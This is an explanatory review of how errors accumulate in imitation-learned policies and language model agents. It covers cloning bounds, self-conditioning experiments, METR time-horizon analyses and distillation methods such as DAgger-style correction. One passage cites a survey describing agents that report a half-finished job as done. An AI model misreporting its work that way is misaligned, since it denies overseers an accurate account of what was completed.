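1. Training picks the policy that gives the recorded runs the highest probability. If the expert is one of the candidates, a policy with very different runs is unlikely to beat it on N independent recordings. With 99% probability, the squared distance between the winner's runs and the expert's is at most 2 ln(100|Π|)/N. The horizon doesn't appear, because each run counts as one example whatever its length.
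2. Suppose the policy would match a particular expert run with probability q. Its chance of departing from that run is 1 − q, which is never more than 2(1 − √q). The average of 2(1 − √q) over the expert's runs is exactly the squared distance. So the chance of any departure during a run is no greater than the squared distance.
3. A run without a departure has no extra cost, and a run with one costs at most R more. The expected extra cost is therefore at most R × 2 ln(100|Π|)/N.

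Suppose training chooses among 2^1000 policies and has 100,000 recorded runs. The learned policy then departs from the expert in at most 1.4% of runs, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. For a network with billions of parameters, counting policies this way gives no useful bound. The result is more useful for explaining how performance loss depends on the length of a run than for predicting an actual error rate.

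The limit can still depend on the horizon T through R or |Π|. If a run either passes or fails, R is 1. If a run can lose up to 1 point at every step, R is T and the limit grows in proportion to T. |Π| stays fixed if the agent uses the same policy at every step, but ln|Π| grows with T if each step has its own rule. When both R and ln|Π| grow with T, the limit grows as T². This is consistent with the 2020 result, where the learner had to work out the right action for each situation separately at each step.

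Rajaraman and colleagues had already found a version of this effect in 2021 for policies that choose actions with a linear formula. The upper bound on the performance lost by cloning grew with T² when each step had its own weights, but only with T when all steps shared the same weights. With shared weights, a recorded run of T steps provides T examples of the same rule, rather than one example for each of T rules.

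Foster and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the policies, querying the expert cannot improve on log-loss cloning in the worst case. If the expert acts randomly, the guarantee is weaker, and the cloned policy's shortfall relative to the expert may shrink only with the square root of the number of recordings. In experiments that included a simulated walking robot, an Atari game and a small language model that generated strings of matched brackets, the shortfall depended little on the horizon.

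### The score that matters belongs to the run

An average per-action score is still not enough. The two filing assistants have the same 1% error rate, but one makes at least one error in 63% of its runs and the other in 2%. If a tester had measured those errors on the archivist's recordings, and one departure could spoil a whole run of 100 steps, the assistants would average at most 63 and 2 extra bad steps per run. Foster and colleagues' theorem controls the share of runs with a departure, not the average per-action error.

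Average log loss has the same limitation. Multiplying it by the number of steps, T, gives an upper limit on the chance of a departure. With a loss of 0.001 per action, that limit is 1% over 10 steps but 100% over 1,000, which rules nothing out. Low per-action error is enough if it is low compared with 1/T, or if the training conditions ensure that few whole runs go wrong.

### When the model can't copy the expert

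The first step of the proof requires the expert to be among the candidate policies. This often fails in *distillation*, where a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Even the best small model then makes some errors. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that the trained model can be worse than this best model by a factor that grows in proportion to the horizon. It concludes that efficient training methods probably cannot avoid this in the worst case. It left open whether querying the expert would help.

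*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which on-policy interaction helps. The learner only has to represent the expert's *value function*, which gives the total reward to expect after each action if the expert takes over from there. This can be much simpler than the expert's policy. An archivist may have complicated habits about which folder to create first, but if the order makes no difference, the value function is the same for every order and a small model doesn't need to learn the habits.

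Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert in situations that the learner reaches. In simulated control tasks with an expert network 64 units wide, OVI did better than cloning and DAgger, and its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much narrower than the expert's. Viano and colleagues also prove that recordings alone can't provide the same guarantee without further assumptions. But their bound on the number of queries grows with the fifth power of the horizon, so the guarantee has little practical use for long runs.

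### Continuous actions and exponential growth

A robot's action is often a set of continuous quantities, such as forces or angles, so a policy can get very close to the expert's action but will almost never match it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this difference undermines the earlier guarantees. It gives a learning problem in which the average numerical error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while 100% of actions still fail to match exactly.

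In Simchowitz and colleagues' main result, the small numerical errors grow exponentially over the run, even though the system is *stable*. They assume it is stable both when nobody controls it and when the expert does. Stability here means that the effect of a disturbance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step, apart from a constant factor. If a disturbance keeps 90% of its size at each step, about 12% of it is left after 20 steps.

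The problem is hard because the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. The proof uses two systems that look identical in the expert's recordings. Each has two coordinates, x and y. Because x is always zero in the recordings, they show how the expert responds to y but not to x. Without control, a link between x and y keeps the first system stable. The expert's response to y removes that link, and the expert compensates with a response to x that differs between the two systems.

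For one choice of numbers from the paper's family of examples, a learner that copies the response to y multiplies x at each step by 1.4 + a in the first system and by a − 0.9 in the second, where a is the learner's own response to x. Setting a to −0.5 makes the first system stable but gives a factor of −1.4 in the second. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which gives factors of 1.15 and −1.15. Any error in x then grows by 15% per step in either system, and after 50 steps it is over 1,000 times as large. The initial error comes from the task's first step, which requires an action that the learner can only approximate.

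In the general theorem, the error over T steps grows to at least 1.05^T times the error on the expert's recordings, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The theorem applies to every training method that uses only recordings, including methods that are given the penalty for each action, provided that the resulting policy is "simple", meaning that it responds smoothly to changes in the situation, has no memory, and adds either no random noise or the same noise in every situation. If the system itself may be unstable, errors can grow as fast as 2^T for any policy, even one with memory.

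Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their difficult stable system. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out recordings fell, but it performed worse in actual runs. Over long runs, doing nothing and acting at random both beat every trained policy, because disturbances in this system fade unless a controller amplifies them. The system was not built for any practical purpose, so the experiment shows that the failure is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

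There are several possible remedies, most of which give up one of the properties of a simple policy.

- *Action chunking*: the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before looking again. In a stable system, errors fade in the meantime. Chunks of four and eight actions avoided exponential growth in the simulation.
- *Diffusion policies*: the policy generates an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, so the amount and kind of randomness can vary with the situation. These policies did better than ordinary cloning and improved further with chunking.
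- *Memory*: a policy that remembers its last action and the result can work out which system it is in and respond correctly. A policy without memory can sometimes get a similar effect by alternating between the two possible responses.
- *More varied recordings*: if the expert's runs cover a sufficiently spread-out range of situations, ordinary cloning has only limited error growth. This requires the expert's control to make disturbances fade, though the uncontrolled system need not be stable. Adding noise to the expert's actions, as DART does, is one way to get such recordings.

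The first three work on the systems that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, but nobody has shown in general when they are enough.

### The results side by side

| Result | Actions | Recoverability | Loss or error measure | Access to expert | Growth with horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaraman and colleagues, 2020 | Discrete | Not assumed | Exact match | Recordings or queries | T² |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, 2020, known dynamics | Discrete | Not assumed | Exact match | Recordings | T^1.5 |
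| Rajaraman and colleagues, 2021 | Discrete | One error costs at most μ | Exact match, on the learner's situations | Queries | μT |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, 2021 | Discrete | One error costs at most μ | Exact match | Recordings | T² |
| Foster and colleagues, shared policy | Mainly discrete | Not assumed | Log loss over whole runs | Recordings | None if R is fixed, T if each step has a cost |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, simple policy | Continuous | Stable system | Squared error | Recordings | At least 1.05^T, up to a ceiling |
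| Simchowitz and colleagues, varied recordings | Continuous | Expert makes disturbances fade | Squared error | Recordings | At most T |

The growth rates in the last two rows are relative to the error on the expert's recordings. Those in the other rows are for the extra loss given a fixed number of recorded or interactive runs.

### Agents that write their actions as text

A language model agent writes its actions as *tokens*, short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. It can reproduce an expert's action exactly, and developers normally train it with log loss, so Foster and colleagues' assumptions fit it better than assumptions about continuous control do. They fit less well when the text encodes a quantity, such as the position of a tap on a screen.

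The same network also chooses every action, which satisfies the condition about a shared policy. An agent that sees its whole history practically never meets the same situation twice, so |S| is enormous and limits based on it are useless. The agent has to generalise from similar histories. Its memory gives it a chance to notice that a command had an unexpected effect and to adjust, which the simple policies in the exponential result cannot do.

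Two other assumptions are more doubtful. The guarantees assume that the agent can copy whoever made the recordings, but a small model may be unable to copy a larger one, and no model can copy a human archivist who relies on knowledge that isn't in the recordings. They also assume that the agent will face the same mix of tasks in use as in the recordings. A new user with an unusual file store breaks that assumption before the agent has made any mistake.

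An agent can recover from some errors but not others. A single value of μ has to cover the worst case, so one possible permanent deletion makes it very large. The handover argument behind DAgger's guarantee also lets a tester count errors by type. Suppose that, in the situations it reaches itself, an agent makes reversible errors in 1% of its actions and irreversible errors in 0.01%. Each reversible error adds two steps, and each irreversible error counts as 100. Over 100 actions, the reversible errors add at most 2 expected steps and the irreversible ones at most 1. The irreversible errors account for a third of this total, although they are only about 1% of all errors. Counting an irreversible error as 100 steps is still too lenient if it can destroy something worth far more than the task.

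These limits can also be far too pessimistic, because they treat any departure from the expert as a possible failure. Two phone agents in the DigiData tests had equal step accuracy. If their errors were independent, the limit on extra cost over nine steps would be about 96% of R, which is almost no limit, but both agents completed more than 40% of their tasks.

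## 2025–2026: How errors accumulate in language model agents

Theory limits how badly a policy can do over a long run, but a real agent may do much better than this limit. The simplest prediction of an agent's performance assumes that errors are independent, that every action is equally likely to fail, and that the agent never repairs a failure. Language model agents depart from this prediction in both directions. Some make more mistakes once they have made one, yet many finish long tasks that their per-action scores suggest they would fail.

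### An agent reads its own output

A language model takes in text and writes a continuation. A program called a harness turns the model into an agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. When the model writes a command, the harness carries it out and adds the command and its result to the text. This growing record is the model's *context*, which the model rereads before writing each new command.

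The filing assistant's earlier commands are therefore part of the input to its next one, and a mistake can affect later choices in two ways. It can change the file store, as any agent's mistake could. It also stays in the context as a sample of the assistant's work, and models learn in training to continue a text as it has gone so far. The second effect can occur even if the mistake changed nothing outside the text.

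### A thousand actions

Suppose a task needs 1,000 actions, all of them must be right, and the agent can't repair a mistake. To finish half of its attempts, the agent needs a per-action accuracy p where p^1000 = 0.5, so p is about 99.93%, or one error in roughly 1,400 actions. To finish 80% of its attempts, it needs an accuracy of about 99.98%.

An agent that can repair its mistakes needs much less accuracy on each action. If it errs on 1% of its actions, it makes an average of ten mistakes in a 1,000-action run. If it repairs 93% of them, only about 0.07% of its actions do lasting damage, and it finishes about half of its runs. An offline test that scores each action separately would give this agent 99%. Multiplying that accuracy over 1,000 actions, as if no mistake could be repaired, would give a predicted success rate of one run in about 23,000.

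Success at long tasks therefore indicates very few errors, recovery from errors, or both, and a tester can't determine which from the success rate alone. The 50% may also be an average over unlike tasks, since an agent could always succeed at half of them and always fail at the rest.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved for the longest run that an agent can complete at a given success rate s. If each step succeeds with probability p and the agent cannot recover from errors, that length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

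| Accuracy per step | Longest run at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a benchmark score but makes the achievable run ten times as long. Progress can look slow on tests of single steps while the length of task that an agent can finish grows exponentially. The computer scientist Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk to opposite effect, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes one token at a time and reads its own earlier tokens as it goes.)

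### Looking up and adding

The formula holds only if a model's accuracy stays constant, and Sinha and colleagues tested whether it does. A realistic task mixes planning (choosing the steps) with execution (carrying them out). To isolate execution, they gave each model the whole plan and all the knowledge it needed.

The model received a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. Sinha and colleagues scored a turn as correct if the reported total had changed by the right amount from the previous turn, so a wrong total did not automatically make the next turn wrong.

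They ran this test 100 times on each of seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told the models to answer without reasoning first. Five of the seven were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn. Accuracy on individual turns in fact fell as the runs went on.

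Models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they did only one half of the task, either looking up numbers or adding pairs of them. When they kept a running total of numbers supplied directly, their accuracy declined slowly, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to keep track of a changing total while doing something else.

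Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller models that did just as well on the first turn. A single-turn benchmark would have shown almost no difference between them.

### Errors that breed errors

The decline had two plausible causes. The context gets longer with every turn, and models often do worse on long texts. Or the model's own mistakes, visible in the context, might make further mistakes more likely, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*.

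To separate the effect of a run's length from the effect of earlier errors, researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

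The experimenters controlled how many errors each history contained. Counting mistakes in ordinary runs would have been weaker evidence, since mistakes can cluster there simply because some runs contain harder sums. The result also differs from the Mario and racing kart examples, where mistakes led to unfamiliar places. In this task, the work after an error was still one lookup and one addition, and only the record of past answers had changed.

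Larger models stayed accurate over longer runs, but size did not help with self-conditioning, in which errors in a model's history lead it to make more errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but inserting errors into the history still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its context. After many wrong answers, the most likely continuation is another wrong answer, and larger models are better at finding likely continuations.

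Reasoning before answering made a bigger difference. The Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode, trained with reinforcement learning, in which they write out their reasoning first. In this mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every answer in the history was wrong. This may have been because reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right instead of continuing the text plausibly, or because the set-up deleted the reasoning from previous turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

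Other remedies worked less well.

- Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step, without the special training, did not remove the effect.
- Telling models to recheck their last total helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.
- Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly.
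- Deleting all but the most recent turns from the context helped a good deal. That suits a running total, where only the last figure matters. An assistant that has to remember which folders it has already sorted can't forget so freely.

Reasoning also let models do more in a single answer. Sinha and colleagues looked for the most additions a model could complete at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not get beyond six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's figure would mean one uncorrected error in about 10,000 additions. The figures for these 2025 models are rough, because cost limited the tests to 20 to 50 runs each.

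To get a rough idea of how much self-conditioning matters outside an artificial task, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks. They looked for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake, and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form) resembled self-conditioning. One WebShop agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

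These percentages are suggestive at best. Sinha and colleagues say that judging whether a step in such a task is correct is subjective. An agent may also repeat itself because it has no better idea, which would happen even if it could not see its earlier attempts. Nobody planted errors in these runs, so the notes can't show whether an agent repeated itself for that reason or because it saw its earlier attempts.

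### Task length and half-lives

The largest body of data on long tasks comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against task length. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

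Despite its name, a time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent works or how many actions it takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. The data therefore can't provide a per-action error rate, but they show how success falls as tasks get longer.

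Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the decline works like radioactive decay. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Its hazard rate is then constant, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

0.5^(t/h),

where h is the 50% time horizon, or half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

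The formula also gives the task length for any other success rate p as h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). This is about a third of the half-life for 80% success, a seventh for 90%, and a seventieth for 99%. METR had estimated task lengths for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered that close enough to a third, given the noise in the data.

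One would expect a constant hazard if a long task is a chain of necessary subtasks and the agent rarely recovers from failing one. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence for this explanation. He also noticed that a constant hazard did not fit the human professionals, who succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, 12 hours would be eight half-lives and they would succeed only about 0.4% of the time, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, though Ord pointed out that the pattern could also come from pooling people of different ability.

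### A hazard that falls

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis that used the Weibull distribution, which adds one number, k, to the half-life formula:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k).

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is less than 1, and rises if k is more than 1. Every AI model in the reanalysis had a k below 1, and most were near 0.6. For the human professionals, k was about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but k had changed little over the years.

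*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks, one that does not rely on errors accumulating. It treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, like a chess opponent's rating. In the simplest version, the chance of success is h/(h + t), where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. In this model, a longer task is harder as a whole, and failure is not tied to any particular minute of the run.

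| Task length, compared with the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Falling hazard, k = 0.6 | Falling hazard, k = 0.37 | Difficulty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99.3% | 96% | 88% | 99.0% |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% | 33% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 9% |

The accounts differ little near the middle, where METR's data is most reliable, but greatly at the ends. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, a constant hazard implies 99% success on tasks that take a person about four minutes. A Weibull with k = 0.6 implies 99% success only on tasks of about 16 seconds. Ord reports that METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts the 99% horizon 20 times further out. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain.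 METR does not publish them because estimating them would require many more very short tasks.

High reliability matters most when a failed run can do serious harm, but extrapolations to high reliability depend almost entirely on which curve the analyst chooses.

### Longer tasks or harder ones

The data in Ord's second piece record whether an agent completed tasks of different lengths, not when in a run it went wrong. They don't directly show that an agent becomes safer as it gets further into a run, although the title suggests it does. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve.

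Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on each task, with a half-life of eight hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. On average, it succeeds at 58% of one-hour tasks. If the hazard were the same for all tasks, it would succeed at about 12% of four-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds at 36%, because it fails nearly all the hard ones and still completes most of the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

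Other METR figures indicate that tasks differ this much. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed all six times on only one task in 64. Success therefore depended mostly on the task itself, not on chance errors during a run.

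Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from steady accumulation. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard, by contrast, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes would succeed on 95% of two-minute tasks but only 50% of half-hour ones. An increase in an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

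The flat stretch may be due as much to METR's choice of tasks as to the agents. Nguyen and Fithian also call the assumption that all results are independent "certainly wrong", because related tasks tend to succeed or fail together. They accounted for this by grouping the tasks into families and allowing the results of repeated runs of the same task to be correlated.

### The longest tasks so far

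The horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

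On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task they can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in Ord's 2025 account.

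Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler tested how much this uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

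A week of work must involve many decisions, so these results rule out the most pessimistic reading of the independent-error formula. An agent that got 1% of necessary actions wrong and never recovered would almost never finish a task requiring 1,000 of them. It is harder to say how much of the progress comes from fewer errors and how much from better recovery. METR's original tasks have success criteria that a program can check, and software agents often get a failing test or an error message when they make a mistake.

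Recovery is probably harder when nothing reveals a mistake. Faisal reports that METR also asked models to design AI evaluations that its staff might use, and that the staff judged none of them good enough. He also cites the investor Ramez Naam, who estimated horizons at 80% success of about 9 and 16 minutes on real work inside Google and OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Such work differs from METR's tasks in many ways besides feedback, so the gap does not isolate the effect of recovery.

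### Step accuracy on phones, desktops and websites

METR scores only whole tasks, but researchers have measured both step accuracy and task success for phone and desktop agents, which allows a more direct test of the formula. If errors were independent and agents could not correct them, ln(task success)/ln(step accuracy) would give the number of actions a typical task requires.

| Agent | Test | Step accuracy | Task success | Implied number of actions |
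|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | DigiData, phone | 49.2% | 39.2% | 1.3 |
| Smallest trained agent | DigiData, phone | 67.6% | 35.0% | 2.7 |
| Better of the two agents with equal step accuracy | DigiData, phone | 70.7% | 44.3% | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | OpenCUA, desktop | 67.0% | 4.4% | 7.8 |
| OpenCUA-32B | OpenCUA, desktop | 79.1% | 29.7% | 5.2 |

A person takes about nine steps to complete a phone task in the DigiData collection. But the agents succeeded as often as they would if only one to three steps had to be right, because many of the steps scored as errors did no lasting harm. This implied number of steps varies between agents, so a tester could not calculate it for one agent and use it to predict another's success rate.

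The desktop figures look more like accumulation, perhaps because the OpenCUA test accepts several actions at each step and so counts fewer harmless choices as errors. But they still don't fit the formula, which predicts 16% success for the stronger agent if we assume the 7.8 actions implied by the weaker one. The stronger agent achieved nearly twice that. It may be better at recovering, or its errors may be more concentrated in a few tasks. The step scores ranked the agents fairly well, but ranking agents is much easier than predicting how often each will succeed.

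The WebShop notes point to a different pattern in web agents, where an agent stuck in a loop of useless searches can choose a wrong action at nearly every remaining step. Such a run adds many errors to the per-step average but counts as only one failed task.

### On course or derailed

In their survey of research on long tasks, Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision, report a half-finished job as done, or drift away from the goal. These failures suggest an alternative to treating errors as independent, in which a run is either on course or off course.

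The extreme case is an agent that never recovers from its first error, like the cloned policy in the T²ε example. If it has a 0.1% chance of making that first error at each step, about 90% of its 100-step runs are error-free, although 4.9% of all its actions are wrong. Putting 4.9% into the formula for independent errors would give fewer than 1% error-free runs. The share of error-free runs falls with length as 0.999^T, exactly as it would for an agent that makes isolated, irreparable errors at a rate of 0.1%. Success rates at different task lengths therefore can't distinguish the two agents, and a tester would have to examine the individual actions in each run.

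The evidence from inside runs supports derailment only in part. The repeated mistakes on WebShop and ALFWorld fit it well. But in the experiment with planted errors, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which looks more like a gradual decline than a sudden one. The phone agents often finished their tasks despite many steps that the scoring marked wrong, so leaving the expected path need not be permanent. GPT-5's results suggest that the chance of failure depends heavily on the task, whereas in the simple model it is the same for all tasks of the same length.

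Chen and colleagues found 1,419 papers in their main search, but only 10 dealt chiefly with why long tasks go wrong, how reliability scales, or how to oversee agents that run for a long time. They added 128 more through a second search aimed mostly at these topics. They treat METR's trend as a reported measurement and not a law, and leave open whether any general theory can predict an agent's reliability on long tasks.

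## 2025–2026: Training language model agents on their own mistakes

Developers often train a small language model agent by having it imitate a larger one. The larger model, called the teacher, attempts many tasks, and they keep the successful runs, such as those whose final code passes its tests. *Fine-tuning* then adjusts the smaller model, called the student, to give a higher probability to each action the teacher took, given everything earlier in the run.

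This is behavioral cloning with the teacher in place of the human driver, even if only the successful runs are kept. Any recoveries in the data are from the teacher's own mistakes, which differ from those a smaller model makes.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far student models drift from the expert model they were trained to imitate. They collected 50 runs per model on ten programming tasks. At each turn, they converted the run's history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers representing its content, then measured the distance between the students' histories and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising more slowly after that. Part of this distance may reflect harmless differences in style or approach.

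### Who acts, who labels and how often

Three alternatives let the student's own actions shape the situations it learns from.

In reinforcement learning from final outcomes, the student attempts the whole task and a program checks the result. Training makes the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. The single piece of feedback for the entire run doesn't identify which actions mattered. GRPO, a common version, compares several attempts at the same task, so the student learns nothing from a task it always fails.

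In on-policy distillation, the student also acts alone, but the teacher grades every token the student writes. In DAgger-style correction, the teacher writes the action it would have taken in each situation, and the student learns to predict that action.

| Method | Who produces the situations | Who supplies the labels | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successful runs | Teacher | Teacher, by its own actions | Every token |
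| Reinforcement learning from outcomes | Student | A check of the final result | Once per run |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Teacher, by grading the student's tokens | Every token |
| DAgger-style correction | Student and teacher | Teacher, by writing the action it would take | Every token |

Grading requires the teacher's probability for each token, which developers usually can't get from a closed commercial model. DAgger-style correction needs only the teacher's text.

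### Grading every token

*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Cloning is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a teacher grade each of the novice's own moves. The company credits DAgger as an inspiration.

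The grade uses a quantity called the reverse KL divergence, which is the average, over the tokens that the student writes, of

ln(student's probability for the token / teacher's probability for it).

If the student gave a token a probability of 80% and the teacher gave it 8%, that token contributes ln 10, or about 2.3. The average is zero if the two models always assign the same probabilities.

In one example, a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as ordinary arithmetic. The teacher model penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. This helps to locate the original mistake, but similar grading could miss harmful actions by agents, because they may look like natural continuations of a run that has already gone wrong.

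Thinking Machines Lab tested on-policy distillation on mathematics and chat, not on agents that use tools. A student model with 8 billion parameters had reached 60% on a set of competition problems after fine-tuning on 400,000 examples. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% with about 77,000 more prompts. The company estimated by extrapolation that fine-tuning alone would need about 2 million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computation to match this.

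Long runs with tools are harder to train on. *TCOD* (2026) finds that the student diverges further from the teacher with each turn as errors accumulate, which makes training unstable. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern that longer training does not fix. Its method lets the teacher take some of the turns at first and gradually returns them to the student, much as DAgger reduces the expert's share of control.

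### Handing over to an expert mid-run

Lauffer and colleagues instead have the student start a programming task, then switch to an expert model at a random point within the first 30 turns. The expert finishes the task without being told that another model took the earlier steps. If the final code passes its tests, the student trains on the expert's part of the run. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, then the expert found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

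They evaluated the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub that an agent solves by submitting a code change (a *patch*) that passes the tests. Their 32B student solved 31.2% at the start and 36.0% after training on 3,000 complete runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When about a third of those runs were replaced with 961 mid-run corrections, the student solved 40.0%, which is 20 more tasks than with complete expert runs alone, from almost the same number of runs.

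Their experiments also show that a successful run can be bad training data. Some runs passed every test even though the agent had repeated an identical command or read files in small pieces for 20 or more turns in a row. These made up only 3.6% of the runs for the 32B student, but leaving them in the training data reduced its score from 40.0% to 36.4%. Training on the student's own turns as well as the expert's reduced it to 31.8%, almost cancelling the benefit. All these runs had passed a check of the final result, even though they contained turns that made the student worse when it trained on them.

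The timing of the expert's intervention may also matter. Scores rose slightly with later handovers, from 31.0% to 32.6%, a difference of only eight tasks. *UOPD* (2026) gives more direct evidence from an experiment that replaced a single student action with a teacher action and then returned control to the student. The rest of the run improved more when the teacher had low confidence in the student's original action.

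DAgger's guarantee does not apply to the corrections, because the expert determines the situations after the handover. Lauffer and colleagues also collected the student's part of the runs before training, so those situations become less typical of the ones the student reaches as it improves.

### Alternating control turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. Their students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was Qwen3-Coder, a programming model with 30 billion. They trained the students on 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, another collection of real GitHub problems with tests. Each of the five training rounds had these steps:

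1. The student and teacher work through 512 tasks together. At each turn, the teacher takes control with probability β, and otherwise the student does.
2. Whichever model acts, the teacher also supplies the action it would choose in that situation.
3. The researchers discard runs that end without a valid patch, and train the student to predict the teacher's actions in the rest.
4. They lower β for the next round, from 1.0 to 0.8 and then to 0.6, where it stays.

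The teacher therefore still controlled most turns at the end of training. With a 40% chance per turn, the student would control all ten turns in a given stretch about once in 9,500 times, so the data contain few situations that follow a long series of the student's own choices. DAgger's guarantee requires β to approach zero on average. The training procedure also seems to use only the newest batch in each round, whereas DAgger keeps all the earlier data.

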